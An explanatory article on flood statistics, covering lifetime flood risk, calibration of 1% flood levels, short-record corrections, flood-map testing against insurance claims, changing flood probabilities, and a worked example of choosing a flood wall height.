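Designers can also choose an acceptable chance of flooding over a structure's lifetime and calculate the flood level to design for. To keep the chance of flooding over 50 years down to 10%, they need a level with an annual chance of being exceeded of 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or 0.21%, which is roughly the 475-year flood. The 50-year flood has a 64% chance of occurring in that time, which surprises people who assume that a 50-year building only needs protection from the 50-year flood.

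Coyote Valley Dam is an example of how easily people forget this. Its designers expected water to reach the spillway in floods rarer than one in 50 years. Over the 67 years since the dam was completed in 1959, the chance of at least one such flood would be 74%. Yet Jasperse and colleagues found that operators would now regard any spill as a failure.

### Why one river can't settle it

If engineers estimate that a river has a 1% chance each year of exceeding a certain level, 50 years without exceeding it is only weak evidence that the estimate was sound or too cautious, though residents might draw either conclusion. The river would stay below that level for 50 years 61% of the time if the annual chance were 1%, and 36% of the time if it were 2%. Such a record is therefore less than 1.7 times as likely with a 1% annual chance as with a 2% chance.

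| Floods above the level in 50 years | If the true chance is 1% | If the true chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

One flood is even weaker evidence, and two would be suspicious but far from conclusive. If the true annual probability were 2%, the river would have to stay below the level for about 148 years before the chance of such a long run fell below 5%. By then the climate, the catchment and probably the river channel would have changed.

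The years used to estimate the level can't help either, because any huge flood among them has already raised the estimate.

### Pooling the gauges

Analysts can test the calibration of flood estimates by pooling records from many rivers when one river's record provides too little evidence. They estimate the 1% level at each gauge from the early part of its record, then count the later years in which a flood exceeds it. With 500 gauges and 40 later years at each, calibrated estimates should produce about 200 exceedances in 20,000 gauge-years. If the gauge-years were all independent, the count would fall between about 172 and 228 in 95% of such tests. A count of 280 would then be strong evidence that the estimated levels were too low.

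However, floods at neighbouring gauges, like forecasts for neighbouring places, often involve the same storm. If each storm that exceeds the 1% level does so at ten gauges, the 200 expected exceedances come from only 20 expected storms. The actual number of storms could easily be 12 or 29, so there could be anywhere from 120 to 290 exceedances, and 280 would no longer be surprising. For this purpose, the 20,000 gauge-years provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

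Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole years across a region, which keeps together the readings from all the gauges that one storm affected. They can also test the 10% level, where errors are easier to detect because it should produce ten times as many exceedances as the 1% level. But a curve can fit the 10% flood well and still be badly wrong about the 1% flood, which lies beyond most of the data.

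Overestimates on one kind of river can also cancel out underestimates on another in the total. If the later years bring more floods than predicted, the count alone can't show whether the original estimates were poor or floods became more frequent.

### Why a short record gives too low a wall

Even a flawless statistical method, applied to a river that never changes, produces 1% levels that floods exceed in more than 1% of years on average, because the river's true distribution is uncertain. Suppose annual peaks follow a normal distribution and an estimate of the 1% level is equally likely to be half a standard deviation too low or too high. The low estimate has a 3.4% chance of being exceeded each year and the high one 0.2%. The average is 1.8%, because an underestimate adds much more risk than an equal overestimate removes.

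The exact size of the effect can be derived. Take a river whose highest levels each year follow a normal distribution, and call the average of n recorded peaks m and their standard deviation s. The usual estimate of the 1% level is

m + 2.326s,

because a normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.326 standard deviations 1% of the time. But m and s are themselves estimates. If X is next year's peak, the quantity

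(X − m) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. X passes the estimated level when this quantity is greater than 2.326/√(1 + 1/n). For ten years of record, that is 2.218, and a t variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds it 2.7% of the time. Hydrologists call this average the expected probability.

The correction is to raise the level until the expected probability is 1%. With ten years of record, this means using m + 2.96s. The last column shows the extra height for a river where s is 1 metre.

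| Years of record | Average chance of exceeding the estimated 1% level | Extra height for a true average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 63 cm |
| 30 | 1.5% | 18 cm |
| 50 | 1.3% | 10 cm |
| 100 | 1.1% | 5 cm |

These figures are only a guide, because real flood peaks are usually skewed and hydrologists often fit a distribution to their logarithms. An extra uncertain quantity, such as the skew, generally makes the problem worse.

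### Whether to build the extra height

Engineers disagree about whether to apply this correction in design. Its supporters argue that flood probabilities are poorly calibrated without it. If a government builds a thousand walls, each to a 1% level estimated from ten years of data, and the rivers resemble the normal example, floods will overtop about 27 walls in an average year instead of the ten the public was told to expect. An insurer who set premiums based on ten would lose money.

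Opponents reply that the correction makes the level itself too high on average. A town with a short flood record would have to pay for a taller wall than an identical town with a long one, even though their rivers behave the same way. On a flood map, the correction would move homes into the high-risk zone only because nobody had installed a gauge earlier. The correction also depends on the assumed distribution, which ten years of data can hardly verify.

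Engineers can also count the same uncertainty twice. Some simulate thousands of possible flood distributions and calculate the damage under each. Those simulations already include the chance that the 1% level is too low, so using a corrected level in them would overstate the danger.

The expected probability is the right figure for estimating the chance of a flood next year given what is known today, since the uncorrected figure is miscalibrated, but not for comparing rivers or for simulations that model the uncertainty separately. The correction alone can't determine how high to build a wall, because that also depends on the wall's cost and the damage a flood would do behind it. For a town with ten years of data, spending a little on better evidence, such as old flood marks or records from similar rivers, may be wiser than spending a lot to make the wall 63 cm higher.

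### Testing a flood map against claims

Flood maps apply these estimates to land. Official maps often outline the area with at least a 1% annual chance of flooding, while some commercial maps give a probability for each property. Both kinds can be tested against insurance claims, but the most obvious comparison is misleading.

A large share of floods can happen outside a map's high-risk zone even when the map is perfectly calibrated, though critics may cite that share against the map. Suppose a region has a million homes, and a perfectly calibrated map gives the 50,000 inside the zone an average annual flood chance of 2% and the 950,000 outside an average of 0.1%. In a typical year, 1,000 homes flood inside the zone and 950 outside, so nearly half of all flooded homes are in "low-risk" areas.

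Insurance makes the share even harder to interpret. Suppose half of the homes inside the zone have flood insurance.

| Average chance outside the zone | Homes insured outside the zone | Claims inside | Claims outside | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as mapped | 5% | 500 | 48 | 9% |
| 0.1%, as mapped | 15% | 500 | 143 | 22% |
| 0.3%, three times the mapped chance | 5% | 500 | 143 | 22% |

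In the last two rows, the claims are the same whether the map is well or poorly calibrated. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst needs the number of insured homes in each group, so that claims per insured home-year can be compared with the mapped probability. If the policies also cover water from blocked drains but the map shows only river flooding, the map will appear to understate the flood risk even if it is well calibrated for rivers.

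Comparing a map with the outline of a real flood shows whether the map has the right extent, but it does not test the annual probability assigned to that flood. The Cockermouth study, for example, tested only where the water went in one flood. A map can reproduce a flood's extent accurately and still be wrong by a factor of three about its annual probability.

Two maps may also disagree about the same house, with one giving it a 0.2% annual chance of flooding and the other 2%. Ten years without a flood would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the first map were right as if the second were. For 10,000 such houses, the first map predicts about 200 floods in ten years and the second about 2,000. A large insurer could probably tell which map was closer, even if a few storms caused most of the floods. A homeowner couldn't tell from the record of one house, and has no good reason to treat either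 figure as precise.

### When the annual chance changes

The lifetime formula assumes the same probability every year. If the probability changes, the chance of getting through n years without a flood is the product of each year's chance of having no flood. If a wall's annual chance of being overtopped rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 60 years, the chance of at least one flood in that time is 70%, rather than the 45% its designers would have calculated by assuming a constant 1%.

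On the river where annual peaks have a standard deviation of 1 metre, a rise of only 30 cm in every peak more than doubles the chance of exceeding the old 1% level, to 2.1%, and a rise of 45 cm triples it. At a gauge with 50 years of data, engineers would need decades to detect this change from floods above that level, so they have to rely on climate models, rainfall records and changes in more ordinary floods.

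Land use also changes flood probabilities. Roofs and roads shed rain that soil would have absorbed, which increases small and medium floods in particular. The difference is often smaller in the most extreme storms, because saturated soil sheds water too. Estimates based on records from before a catchment became a suburb may therefore be too low, by more for the 10% flood than for the 1% flood.

A dam and the rules for operating it both affect floods downstream. In the Lake Mendocino simulations, the capped ensemble rules lowered the 0.2%-annual-chance peak flow at Hopland by 5% but hardly changed the 1%-annual-chance flow. The rules could have a much greater effect at a larger dam that controlled more of its basin, and anyone estimating flood levels downstream would need to know which rules were in force.

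### One best estimate or several

Suppose a town on the same river, where annual peaks currently average 4 metres, has to choose one of three flood walls, costing £10 million, £16 million and £23 million. Each flood that overtops the wall does £10 million of damage. The table gives each wall's cost plus the expected damage over 60 years, in millions of pounds, without discounting future losses. All figures are invented.

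| Wall height | Peaks stay the same | Peaks average 40 cm higher | Peaks average 80 cm higher | Largest excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 m | 16.4 | 27.2 | 50.1 | 25.0 |
| 6.9 m | 17.1 | 19.7 | 26.7 | 1.6 |
| 7.5 m | 23.1 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 6.7 |

The lowest wall is the best choice for today's river and would save £0.7 million if nothing changed, but it would cost an extra £7.5 million if the peaks rose by 40 cm. The town would need to be more than 90% sure of no change to prefer it, even if the peaks could rise by no more than 40 cm. The middle wall is never far from the best choice, so the town can start building before disagreements about climate projections are settled.

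Another option is to build a low wall now, on foundations strong enough for a taller one later. That would be a poor use of money here, because the middle wall costs only £0.7 million more overall than the lowest one if the river doesn't change, and stronger foundations would probably cost more than that. Building in stages makes more sense when extra height is expensive and the town is likely to learn within a decade or two whether it needs a taller wall. Someone also has to decide in advance what evidence would trigger the extension, or the wall may not be raised until a flood shows that it is too low.

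The seasonal cap at Lake Mendocino follows similar reasoning. In the simulations, using the ensemble without the cap stored the most water, but the capped rules reduced the rarest spills by about twice as much. The cap also limits how much extra water operators can hold when a forecast fails, as one did in February 2019.

Which design holds up best across several futures depends on which futures the planners include. If they added a rise of 1.2 metres to the table, the middle wall would cost £42.7 million under that rise and the highest £29.4 million, so the highest wall would have the smallest worst-case excess. Someone who thought that rise far-fetched could reasonably ask why it should decide the choice. Planners therefore have to judge how likely each future is, even if they don't give it a probability.
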